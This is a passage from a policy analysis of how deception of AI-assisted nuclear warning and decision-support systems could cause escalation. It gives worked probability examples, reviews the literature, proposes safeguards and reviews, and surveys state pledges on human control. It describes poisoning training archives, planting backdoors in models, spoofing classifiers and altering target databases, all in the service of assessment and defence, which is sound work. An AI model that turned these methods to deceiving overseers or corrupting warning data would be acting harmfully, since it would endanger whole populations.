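*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.001².

Replacing 0.001² with this gives the new answer. Counting cases may be easier to follow. In 10 million periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and both sensors would detect about 980 of them. About ten double false alarms would occur by chance, and the adversary would cause the rest.

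| Value of *s* | Real attacks | Chance coincidences | Staged alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 980 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 980 | 10 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.001 | 980 | 10 | 10,000 | 9% |

In the last row, two alarms provide no more evidence than one did before. The sensors are just as accurate, and their record on ordinary days would be the same.

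The danger is that an officer would still believe the 99%. Suppose a state's procedures call for the president to consider a launch once confidence in the warning passes 90%. If *s* is 0.0001, the real confidence is only about 50%, but the officer can't tell this from the display. The officer would report 99% in good faith, and people further up the chain of command would have no reason to question it.

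Once *s* is well above one in a million, false alarms that coincide by chance hardly matter. The odds that a double alarm is real are then roughly the chance that someone is attacking divided by the chance that someone is faking an attack. Both chances tend to rise in a crisis. If each rose to 1 in 100, the probability that a double alarm meant a real attack would still be only about 50%. Officers are therefore justified in taking a warning more seriously in a crisis only if the chance of attack has risen by a larger factor than the chance of deception.

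Sensor trials cannot measure *s*, because *s* combines the probabilities of the first three steps of the chain. If an attacker tries in one period out of 100, gets in on one in ten attempts, and sets off both alarms in one in ten of those intrusions, *s* is 0.0001. The first of those probabilities depends on a foreign government's intentions. The answer can therefore be 90% or 9% depending on the value of *s*, which nobody can measure to within a factor of ten.

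Adding sensors helps only if the attacker cannot manipulate them. With *s* at 0.0001, the probability that the reported attack is real stays at 49% if the same manipulation also deceives a third sensor. It rises to 99.9% if the manipulation cannot affect the third sensor, and that sensor has the same error rates as the others and also reports an attack.

Assuming the worst about *s* is also risky. If the true value is zero but a crew acts as though it were 0.001, they will treat a warning that is 99% likely to be real as only 9% likely to be real.

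### How a false warning could become partly true

A false warning could lead to a launch, but it can also start a slower escalation. In 1980 American bomber crews started their engines in response to a false warning caused by a faulty chip. If a rival's satellites detect preparations like these, the rival has accurate warning of real activity and may raise its own alert. The first state's sensors then pick up that response. The evidence of danger is now genuine, so checking the raw data would no longer show the alarm to be false. *AI International Security* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how a lack of robustness in an AI system can quickly cause a malfunction that can lead to miscalculation and escalation. In the sequence described here, the malfunction has to last only long enough for the other side to see the reaction to it.

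Exposing the fake late may therefore not help much. An assessor should ask what staff do in the first minutes of a warning, before anyone has confirmed it, and which of those actions a rival could observe.

### A missed signal of restraint

The opposite failure is to hide reassuring signals. States in a crisis often try to show that they do not want war, for instance by keeping bombers on the ground or pulling a unit back from a border. If software drops or plays down such a signal, leaders may take its apparent absence as evidence that the other state is willing to fight.

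Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials think there is a 10% chance that a rival is preparing to attack. A rival that is not preparing to attack would send a signal of restraint 80% of the time, and a rival that is preparing would send the same signal as a ruse 10% of the time. Officials who see the signal should lower their estimate to about 1.4%, and officials who see no signal should raise it to about 33%. A summary that leaves out the signal would therefore lead a rational reader to an estimate of about 33% instead of 1.4%, even if every statement in the summary is true.

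Chernavskikh and Palayer give a reason to expect errors here, arguing that software may predict well where physical laws apply, as with a missile's point of impact, but poorly when it has to infer intentions from actions. They wrote this in June 2025, and newer models may do better. But the models are only part of the difficulty, because a rival may not have settled its intentions, and nobody has a large set of nuclear crises with known answers to test against.

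### Faster conventional strikes

Many weapons and sensors serve both conventional and nuclear missions. Russia's Iskander missiles, for example, can carry either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites also support missile defence. A state that attacks such equipment in a conventional war may seem to be disarming its opponent.

AI can make this more likely by increasing the number of strikes and reducing the time for reviewing each one. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, according to AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). An adversary or a third party could alter one entry in a target database and hide it among thousands. If the entry listed a nuclear-capable launcher as an ordinary supply vehicle, the victim would face a real strike on its launcher and have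 to decide whether a larger attack had begun. No public source reports this kind of manipulation, but the strike on the Minab school shows that a wrong database entry can survive review in a fast campaign.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a state that fears losing a conventional war so quickly that it would have no time to make a reasoned nuclear decision. Such a state might adopt launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Manipulation would then become more dangerous even if the attacker's skills stayed the same, because fewer people would check a false warning and they would have less time to catch the error.

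### An intrusion that looks like the start of a first strike

A state planning a nuclear first strike would want to cripple its opponent's warning and command systems beforehand. If the opponent finds an intruder in those systems, it cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy, to interfere in a conventional war, or to prepare for a first strike. The intruder's code may look much the same in each case, and an intruder who has only been reading files might be able to start deleting them within minutes.

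*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (Hoffman and Kim, Georgetown CSET, 2023) describes three ways AI failures could cause escalation in a crisis. Escalation could be accidental if interfering with an opponent's AI causes failures that the attacker did not foresee and that spread to other systems. It could be inadvertent if insecure or badly trained software feeds wrong information into decisions. It could be deliberate if leaders discover that an AI system has been compromised, begin to doubt whether important forces would work or survive, and choose to escalate because war already seems close.

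That last route does not require successful deception, because even if the software's output were correct throughout, the knowledge that someone had gained access to it might be enough to cause escalation. Hoffman and Kim also describe an underlying dilemma in which leaders adopt AI to reduce uncertainty but then face new uncertainty about whether the AI has failed. Their routes are scenarios from policy analysis, not test results, so they help an assessor list possible paths to escalation but do not provide probabilities.

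Damage that spreads unexpectedly deserves particular attention because even a cautious attacker could cause it. The attacker would need an accurate copy of a classified network to find out beforehand whether corrupting a shared data-fusion program would also disable nuclear warning.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine could cover a cyberattack on command or warning systems. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that could permit nuclear use. One is an adversary's action against critically important state or military infrastructure, if disabling it would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The text does not limit such action to bombs and missiles.

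The condition permits a nuclear response but does not require one. The president decides, and the same document lists keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of any use as a principle. An outsider therefore cannot determine the exact threshold from the text. Events also suggest that meeting the condition does not automatically trigger a nuclear response. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, which did not lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to follow up, so Russian leaders might interpret the same damage very differently if the United States had caused it.

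Two of the other conditions depend on Russia receiving "reliable data", one about ballistic missiles launched at Russia or its allies, and the other about a massive launch of aircraft, drones or other aerial weapons that cross the Russian border. The document does not define "reliable". Russia must judge reliability using sensors, software and officers that an adversary might deceive, and outsiders do not know how many independent channels Russia requires.

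### The case that AI adds little risk

Some specialists think this whole line of concern draws attention away from more likely dangers. AI Frontiers' commentary argues that political leaders would neither hand a nuclear decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement. Democratic leaders would face public outrage, while authoritarian ones dislike giving power to anyone. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. (They were published requests, so a secret programme would not appear among them.)

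The argument about human authority is convincing against a machine that launches missiles but much weaker against manipulation, because a deceived president can still make the decision himself. Chernavskikh and Palayer see the danger as people losing the conditions they need to exercise judgement, rather than being removed from the process. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly argue that decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume that the systems leave human judgement intact. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts part of this. It lists miscalculation among its realistic dangers and notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to and shared AI-generated images.

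Slow adoption of AI is a better reason for expecting little added risk inside the nuclear system. According to the commentary, most military uses of AI are in support roles away from the battlefield. In combat, armed forces need AI to find and strike moving targets repeatedly, whereas the targets in nuclear plans are mostly large and chosen in advance. Horowitz adds that militaries want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of validating AI for critical uses has slowed its adoption in the American military. If the warning path contains no machine-learning software, an attacker has none to poison there and would have to work through intelligence summaries and conventional operations, where adoption has been much quicker.

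Redundant sensors also lower the risk, and they lower it greatly if they are independent. At an *s* of one in a million, the two-sensor example still gives about 98%. But this is hard to rely on, because *s* is unknown and software that merges channels may raise it.

Older deception provides the most useful correction to alarming estimates. Americans believed in the 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and both gaps turned out to be imaginary. Forged documents, decoys and bribed officials do not need AI. The assessor should therefore estimate

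added risk = risk with the software − risk without it.

If a forged report deceives 3% of teams working without a model and 4% of teams working with one (again, invented figures), the model accounts for one percentage point. Reporting only the 4% would attribute to the model mistakes that people already make without it. The difference could also be negative, which would mean that fewer teams were deceived with the model than without it.

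### The case that AI lowers it

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) suggests that AI could reduce danger by recognising patterns faster than people and giving leaders more time to decide or to calm the crisis. Horowitz similarly argues that faster detection eases the mental load on decision-makers, who can then think deliberately instead of relying on snap judgement. Better software might also prevent the kind of error that nearly caused disaster in 1983. Shanahan reports that many experts who worry about AI in nuclear command also see benefits, including more consistent detection and tracking.

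Better software can catch honest errors, but it does little about deception that reaches every channel. In the two-sensor example, suppose it cuts each sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, without missing more attacks. The probability that a single alarm reflects a real attack then rises from 9% to about 50%, a large improvement for crews who mostly face natural clutter. With an *s* of 0.0001, however, the probability for a double alarm stays at about 49%, because nearly all false double alarms are staged.

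Extra time is more widely useful, because a deception is harder to sustain the longer it lasts. But it helps only if staff spend it on checking. If commanders respond to faster detection by demanding faster recommendations, the crisis speeds up and the benefit disappears.

Messmer's own reservations are about false positives and a lack of data, since a system trained on data from peacetime or other kinds of crisis may misinterpret a nuclear one. The claim that AI will reduce risk therefore lacks the same evidence as the claim that it will increase risk. Convincing support for either claim would require tests that include both ordinary errors and deliberate deception.

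### Horowitz on trust and secure retaliation

Horowitz explains how both sides of the argument could be right at different times by comparing how effective people think a technology is with how effective it actually is. At first, people overestimate the technology and accept wrong outputs. They then become disappointed, often after accidents, and may trust it less than its performance warrants. He calls this a trust gap and compares it to how leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better repeating rifles. With experience, people's beliefs come to match the technology's performance, which he calls calibration.

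Horowitz considers the early period the most dangerous for stability. During a trust gap, crews may ignore software that has correctly identified a warning as false. He accepts, however, that a small gap could be useful in missile warning as a guard against automation bias.

Horowitz argues that how far a state goes with AI depends above all on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure of this ability has little reason to accept unreliable automation for the sake of speed, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike might accept it. He considers North Korea and perhaps Pakistan more likely to be tempted. Autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may also want machines that cannot disobey. Horowitz presents these as theoretical expectations because AI has barely entered the nuclear field and there is too little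 evidence to test them.

Manipulation makes calibration difficult because an attacker can suddenly change a system's performance without changing its track record. A perfectly calibrated crew would then become overconfident even though its behaviour stayed the same. In the two-sensor example, 99% is the right level of trust until someone can fake both alarms.

Horowitz's claim about secure retaliation does not fit neatly with states' nuclear alert levels. Russia and the United States have the largest and most diverse arsenals, yet Chernavskikh and Palayer list both as keeping forces ready to launch on warning. India and China, with smaller forces, have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. These alert levels don't refute Horowitz's claim, which concerns AI and holds only if other things are equal, but they suggest that habit and doctrine can keep a state on a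 risky footing even when its forces could survive an attack.

In the November 2025 interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace both think AI could make the nuclear world far more dangerous even if deterrence remains intact, by encouraging riskier postures and forcing very short response times.

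### Geist on deception and uncertainty

Much of the fear about AI and nuclear war concerns a disarming strike. If software could combine enough sensor data to find every mobile missile and submarine, a state might destroy its rival's forces in one strike, and a rival that feared this might fire first. Geist (2023) argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that software cannot reliably find them all, and that AI will help states hide their forces more than it helps rivals find them.

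One part of his argument, which Lin (2025) sets out in a review of the book in Arms Control Today, concerns unreliable data. Some information from the battlefield will be false, because a sensor is faulty or an enemy planted it. To use the rest, the searcher needs a theory of what to ignore. It cannot simply derive that theory from more data, because the new data may also be false. The *s* in the two-sensor example is a theory of this kind, and no number of alarms will reveal it.

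The other part comes from computer science. Many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings. More sensors rule out some of them, but the work of reconciling all the data grows faster than computing power, and an answer is useless if it arrives after the missiles have moved. Geist adds that the state whose forces are being hunted will take countermeasures. It knows its own forces best, can test decoys and jamming against its own simulations, and can use AI to improve them.

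Karadeniz (2025), in a review for the journal Insight Turkey, describes "fog-of-war machines", systems that states would use to protect themselves by distorting their opponents' picture of the world. Their parts could include fake signals, altered images, deceptive radar returns and objects built to fool AI classifiers. One method is to make the same evidence support several reasonable interpretations, so that the opponent cannot settle on any of them. A government that can never be sure it has found all of its opponent's missiles would then have good reason not to strike.

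Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who suggest that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. If Geist is right, one strong motive for firing first is weaker.

Lin admires the book but points out limits to the computing argument. The impossibility result applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and approximate answers can take far less computing, although they depend on assumptions that could be wrong. But designers probably can't safely rule out the worst case when a commander faces a deceiver, because a competent deceiver will try to create it.

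A more serious problem for an assessor is that the uncertainty Geist relies on deters a government thinking about attacking but is a hazard for one trying to work out whether it is *under* attack. Decoy launchers that protect a missile force may look like a sudden increase in ready missiles. Techniques that blind a search for submarines may also disturb a warning network. Deception can therefore reduce the fear of a disarming strike while raising *s*, and whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. According to Karadeniz, Geist himself warns that these technologies may increase instability and that false signals can provoke the wrong reaction.

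Geography also matters. Karadeniz finds that the book says little about South Asia or the Middle East. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly safe from a disarming strike for now, but they think smaller ones may become more vulnerable. They name India, Pakistan and North Korea as states that rely on smaller forces. Deception might help such a state hide its missiles. If its leaders doubted that deception would work, they would have a strong reason to act on the first warning, and only a few minutes to do so before a neighbour's missile arrived.

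## Choosing safeguards and limits

An authority that approves software for nuclear warning has to make decisions before anyone can say how likely manipulation is, but it can decide separately for each task. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* notes that using AI to model how warheads age carries much less operational risk than using it for early warning or decision support.

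### Whether to use AI for a task

Suppose a program lowers the chance of a serious mistake by *s* in a crisis that nobody manipulates, and raises it by *c* in a crisis that somebody does. If *a* is the chance of manipulation, the program reduces mistakes overall only if

(1 − *a*) × *s* > *a* × *c*, which is the same as *a* < *s* / (*s* + *c*).

In an invented example, staff without the program reach a badly wrong conclusion in 4% of ordinary crises and 8% of manipulated ones. With the program, they do so in 2% and 20%. So *s* is 2 percentage points, *c* is 12, and the program is worth having if *a*, the chance of manipulation, is below about 14%. If the mistakes the program adds are ten times as harmful as those it prevents, the limit falls to about 1.6%. Nobody knows *a*, but an authority may find it easier to judge whether it is below 1.6% than to estimate it.

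Keeping AI out of attack warning and the drafting of nuclear options leaves an adversary no model to poison or trick in those tasks. Rule-based programs already do the warning work. Exclusion requires no estimate of *a*, and an inspector can check it by listing the installed software, which is much easier than checking whether staff use a model carefully. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses that neglect creative solutions. Officers who write their own menus may miss those solutions too, but a rival can't test its manipulation on copies of them, as it might with a model.

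Excluding AI from warning systems would leave crews checking large numbers of false tracks, and the state would give up any improvement in detection that AI might bring. Exclusion also would not keep out summaries that analysts elsewhere have written with a language model.

Allowing AI only where people have time to check it would keep most of the benefit for intelligence work. The authority can compare the time an independent check takes with the shortest time staff might have. If tracing a summary's sources takes 40 minutes, the tool could be used in a crisis lasting days but not for a fifteen-minute warning. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams asks what human control means if AI has shortened decisions so much that people must rely on it to keep up, and this rule gives a partial answer.

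A tool approved for the morning briefing will still be available when a launch warning arrives. Staff need a set point at which they stop using it, and they need to practice this in exercises. Slow manipulation would still be possible, because staff who have time to check a summary may see no reason to if it looks routine.

Supporters of wider use can point out that none of the four best-known false alarms is known to have been a deception. If honest error is the more common danger, refusing software that reduces it increases everyday risk to guard against an attack that may never come. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites General Anthony Cotton, who as head of Strategic Command argued in 2024 that AI could improve decisions, but added that research must map the cascading risks. The argument for wider use depends on controls that work against deliberate deception, and these controls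 have the least evidence behind them.

On that evidence, exclusion looks right for confirming an attack and for ranking nuclear options against a deadline, while the time test suits intelligence summaries. A classifier that clears clutter for warning crews is the hardest case, because it would save a lot of labour but might discard a real launch. The authority could run it beside the existing rules and let neither program delete what the other has flagged. Crews would then still see the tracks that the old rules flag, so the classifier would save them much less labour.

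### Building it in

The most valuable design safeguard is a warning channel that contains no AI from the sensor to the screen in the conference. If the fused picture shows an attack, officers can compare it with that channel's display. How they combine the two channels affects both missed launches and false alerts. Suppose, again with made-up rates, that a learned classifier catches 99% of launches, a rule-based channel catches 95%, and their misses are independent. If both must agree before anyone acts, the pair catches about 94%. If either one can start a check, the pair catches 99.95%, but crews have more false alerts to investigate. It is better to let either channel start a check but require the AI-free channel, with a second kind of sensor, to confirm an attack. Decoys and false radar echoes can still deceive an AI-free channel, and an attacker who only wants to paralyze decision-making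 may just try to make the two displays disagree.

Using separate suppliers and training data for the satellite and radar software makes it harder for one poisoned archive to corrupt both. The state has to pay for two development teams, and each team has less data to work with. If an archive holds 40 real launches of one missile type, splitting it evenly leaves each supplier 20. The authority also has to check where the suppliers get their models and tools, because two contractors may have adapted the same commercial model or bought the same simulator. Even full separation doesn't protect the fusion software, which combines the two channels.

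Source records let an officer trace a claim back to the image, intercept or sensor that supports it. They make summaries longer and slower to read, and the officer may not have clearance to see the original. In that case, the record could at least give a code for the origin, so that three reports with the same code count as one source. Source records do not protect against a real troop movement that a rival has staged to mislead, or against an insider who can edit both the report and its record.

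Some of the tabletop players wanted to return to the last trusted data. This is possible if engineers regularly store complete copies of the data, the model and its settings where nobody can alter them. The hard part is knowing which copy to trust. If copies are made monthly and an intruder arrived five months ago, the five newest are suspect. Restoring the sixth erases everything the system has learned since then about the rival's forces, which could be a serious loss in a crisis. If the data was poisoned before the first copy was made, every copy will contain the poisoned data and restoring one won't help. Staff might also react to a rumour of tampering by restoring an old version just before a real attack, so they need to practise working without the software while engineers investigate.

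The easiest safeguard to introduce is a rule that AI may raise a hypothesis but not confirm one. An AI alert then prompts people to check other evidence but doesn't count towards the confidence needed to convene a conference or raise an alert. Because a good classifier's alert is evidence, not counting it will delay some true warnings to leaders.

The rule also has a weakness that grows with the number of hypotheses. Suppose the confirming sensor wrongly reports an object in 0.1% of the places it checks. If an attacker can make the AI suggest 50 places, the chance that at least one gets a false confirmation is

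1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

if the errors are independent. Officers who see only the successful match would think they had strong evidence. The display should therefore show how many places the sensor checked, and the sensor should demand as strong a signal in a suggested place as anywhere else. The rule must also cover silence. If the software reports nothing unusual, staff shouldn't treat that as confirmation that nothing is happening, as some at Central Command reportedly did before the strike on the Minab school.

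### What would count as a failed review

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a standard risk framework for AI in American nuclear systems. Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices would write it. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. They would test how often a model invents information when given data similar to what it would process in service, and have operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate various known attacks on the software and its users. DARPA and the AI office would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior defence and energy officials who endorse military requirements for nuclear weapons and approve trade-offs.

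These are sensible tests, but the memo sets no pass mark and gives nobody the job of stopping a deployment. Strategic Command would help write and apply the framework, and then use the software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state, which it describes as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams warns that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately test them. The two proposals would work well together if an independent team ran the Federation's tests on a regular schedule.

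A review needs written conditions for failure, or it will produce a list of concerns and an approval. An authority could reasonably fail a system if any of these were true:

- one fault, altered file or forged report can appear as confirmation in two channels;
- a backdoor or false record that the reviewers planted in a test copy gets past the centre's own checks;
- the crew cannot return to working without the software in the time its task allows;
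- staff cannot trace an output that changed their judgement to its original sources.

Another condition is that people make more mistakes with the software than without it, but this is hard to apply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4% in the share of teams deceived, reviewers would need about 5,300 teams working with the software and as many without. With 50 teams in each group, they could reliably detect only a rise to about 20% or more. Most decisions will therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. Nearly everything will pass if reviewers must show that the software makes things worse, and very little will if its sponsors must show that it doesn't. It makes sense to put the burden on sponsors when the software is used to confirm an attack, and on reviewers when a mistake can be corrected the next day.

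Stopping the software should be easier than starting it. One arrangement would let the commander on duty switch it off without asking anyone, but require the independent reviewers to agree before it came back on. The reviewers would also need the power to withhold approval before first use. Only the secretary of defense could overrule them, in writing and with notice to Congress. Approval would lapse whenever the model, its supplier or its connections changed. A stop rule gives an attacker another way to cause paralysis, but that matters less if crews regularly work without the software.

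### What states have promised

Human control is the limit nuclear-armed states have been most willing to endorse in public, but their statements differ on what the human must control. Britain, France and the United States made a joint pledge in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower one in November 2024. India made its statement in a UN debate on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The General Assembly adopted its own text in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

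The newest understanding is oral. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 20 November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives his words. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

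Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists memo quotes, states as policy that AI should not compromise certain principles.

| Text | What people must control | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Can include warning and advice, but "critical" has no definition |
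| China and the United States, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| American law, fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | What happens after the president decides |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those with AI | The whole system, but not legally binding |
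| India, 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | The decision only |
| China and the United States, 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of an operation, with "major" undefined |

The Assembly adopted its text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it. Since three of the six opponents had pledged something similar in 2022, a vote against the resolution doesn't prove that a state rejects human control.

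General resolutions on military AI have had broader support, though opposition to them has also grown. In 2024 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved one by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly adopted the next by 167 to 5 in 2025, with the United States among the opponents.

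In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV.

### Whether a pledge of human control reaches decision support

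The usual objection to these pledges is that a state can keep all of them while a manipulated program determines what its leader believes. This is plainly correct for a pledge that covers only the decision, since a deceived president still decides. Section 1638 does not solve the problem either, because the manipulation has already succeeded by the time anyone executes the order. Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and notes that states have not agreed on definitions or means of accountability. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

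The objection goes too far if it treats the pledges as worthless. A state that honours even the narrowest one cannot build a system that launches weapons automatically, and it keeps someone in place who can refuse to believe a warning. The 2022 pledge also covers decision support, since a program that summarises intelligence for a president is surely "informing" him. The pledge requires "human control and involvement" in that step but doesn't explain what either means in practice.

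States could supply the missing definition by making promises about procedure. They might pledge, for example, that no AI output will count as confirmation of an attack, or that leaders will always have access to the original evidence behind a warning. The more specific the promise, the harder it is for a rival to check. An inspector might count missiles, but no state will let a rival read the software in its warning centre, and approved software can change the day after an inspection. States could still publish their rules, describe their exercises and compare testing methods. These steps might correct a mistaken belief that a rival has put a machine in charge of its warning system, though they would not catch a state that broke its promises.

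Kimball also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would suit a system that could otherwise act by itself, but one that blocks machines would still let through a human order based on a machine's false report. Moving away from prompt retaliation, another of Kimball's proposals, would do more against manipulation because it gives leaders time to expose a fake. It would help even if states could not agree on what counts as AI. The long-standing obstacle is that a government afraid of losing its forces in a first strike will be reluctant to wait. India has long used a UN resolution to ask the other nuclear powers to lower their alert levels, without much visible effect on the largest arsenals.

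### Leaving each other's warning systems alone

A promise not to interfere with warning systems would address manipulation more directly than a pledge of human control. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war is a partial precedent. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems, if those signs could create a risk of nuclear war. However, it does not forbid interference, and China is not a party.

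Spying and sabotage are hard to tell apart, so under a ban on tampering alone, any intruder who was caught could claim to have been only reading files. A ban on all unauthorised access to listed systems would be easier to verify, because foreign code found in one of them would be a breach whatever its purpose. But intelligence agencies would have to give up a valuable target, and attackers could use the list to find targets. Some systems also serve both nuclear and conventional operations. A state at war would be reluctant to spare American early-warning satellites that were helping to shoot down its conventional missiles.

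Even with the broader ban, usually only the victim could detect a violation, and proving who was responsible might mean revealing how it found the intruder. If a victim discovers half of all intrusions and can convincingly attribute 40% of those, an intruder has only a 20% chance of being exposed. The states could raise that chance by agreeing in advance to answer questions about a suspected intrusion within hours, and by letting engineers from a country both trust examine a copy of the hostile code. A government that knew it was innocent would have good reason to cooperate, especially if a third party had attacked both sides. But the agreement would not bind that third party. It also would not cover forged reports, planted stories or staged troop movements, because none of them requires access to the victim's network.

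### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They match closely, except that the US text uses "SI incidents" where the Chinese text uses "AI incidents", and neither defines an incident.

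The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected it to deal with runaway AI agents and accidental cyberattacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command. A spoofed sensor or a doctored summary might not count as an AI incident, so states that want the channel to cover manipulation should list suspected tampering with warning data as a reason to use it.

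Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'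 from unprecedented summit* (2026).

How much a working channel would help in a false alarm depends on what the other side can send through it. Suppose officers think there is a 10% chance that an attack is real, and the rival calls to deny it. An innocent rival would certainly do so, and a guilty one would perhaps 95% of the time, so the denial lowers the estimate only to about 9.5%. Convincing proof, such as live pictures from the base that supposedly launched, could lower it much further. Suppose an innocent rival could produce such proof in time in 60% of cases, and a guilty one could fake it in 5%. Receiving it would then lower the estimate from 10% to about 1%, but failing to receive it would raise the estimate to about 21%. That is a reason for the two sides to agree beforehand on what each can realistically provide.

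The two governments would also have to protect the channel from forged messages and cloned voices. Staff who have used it for routine exchanges would be more likely to notice a suspicious message. This supports the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before a crisis.
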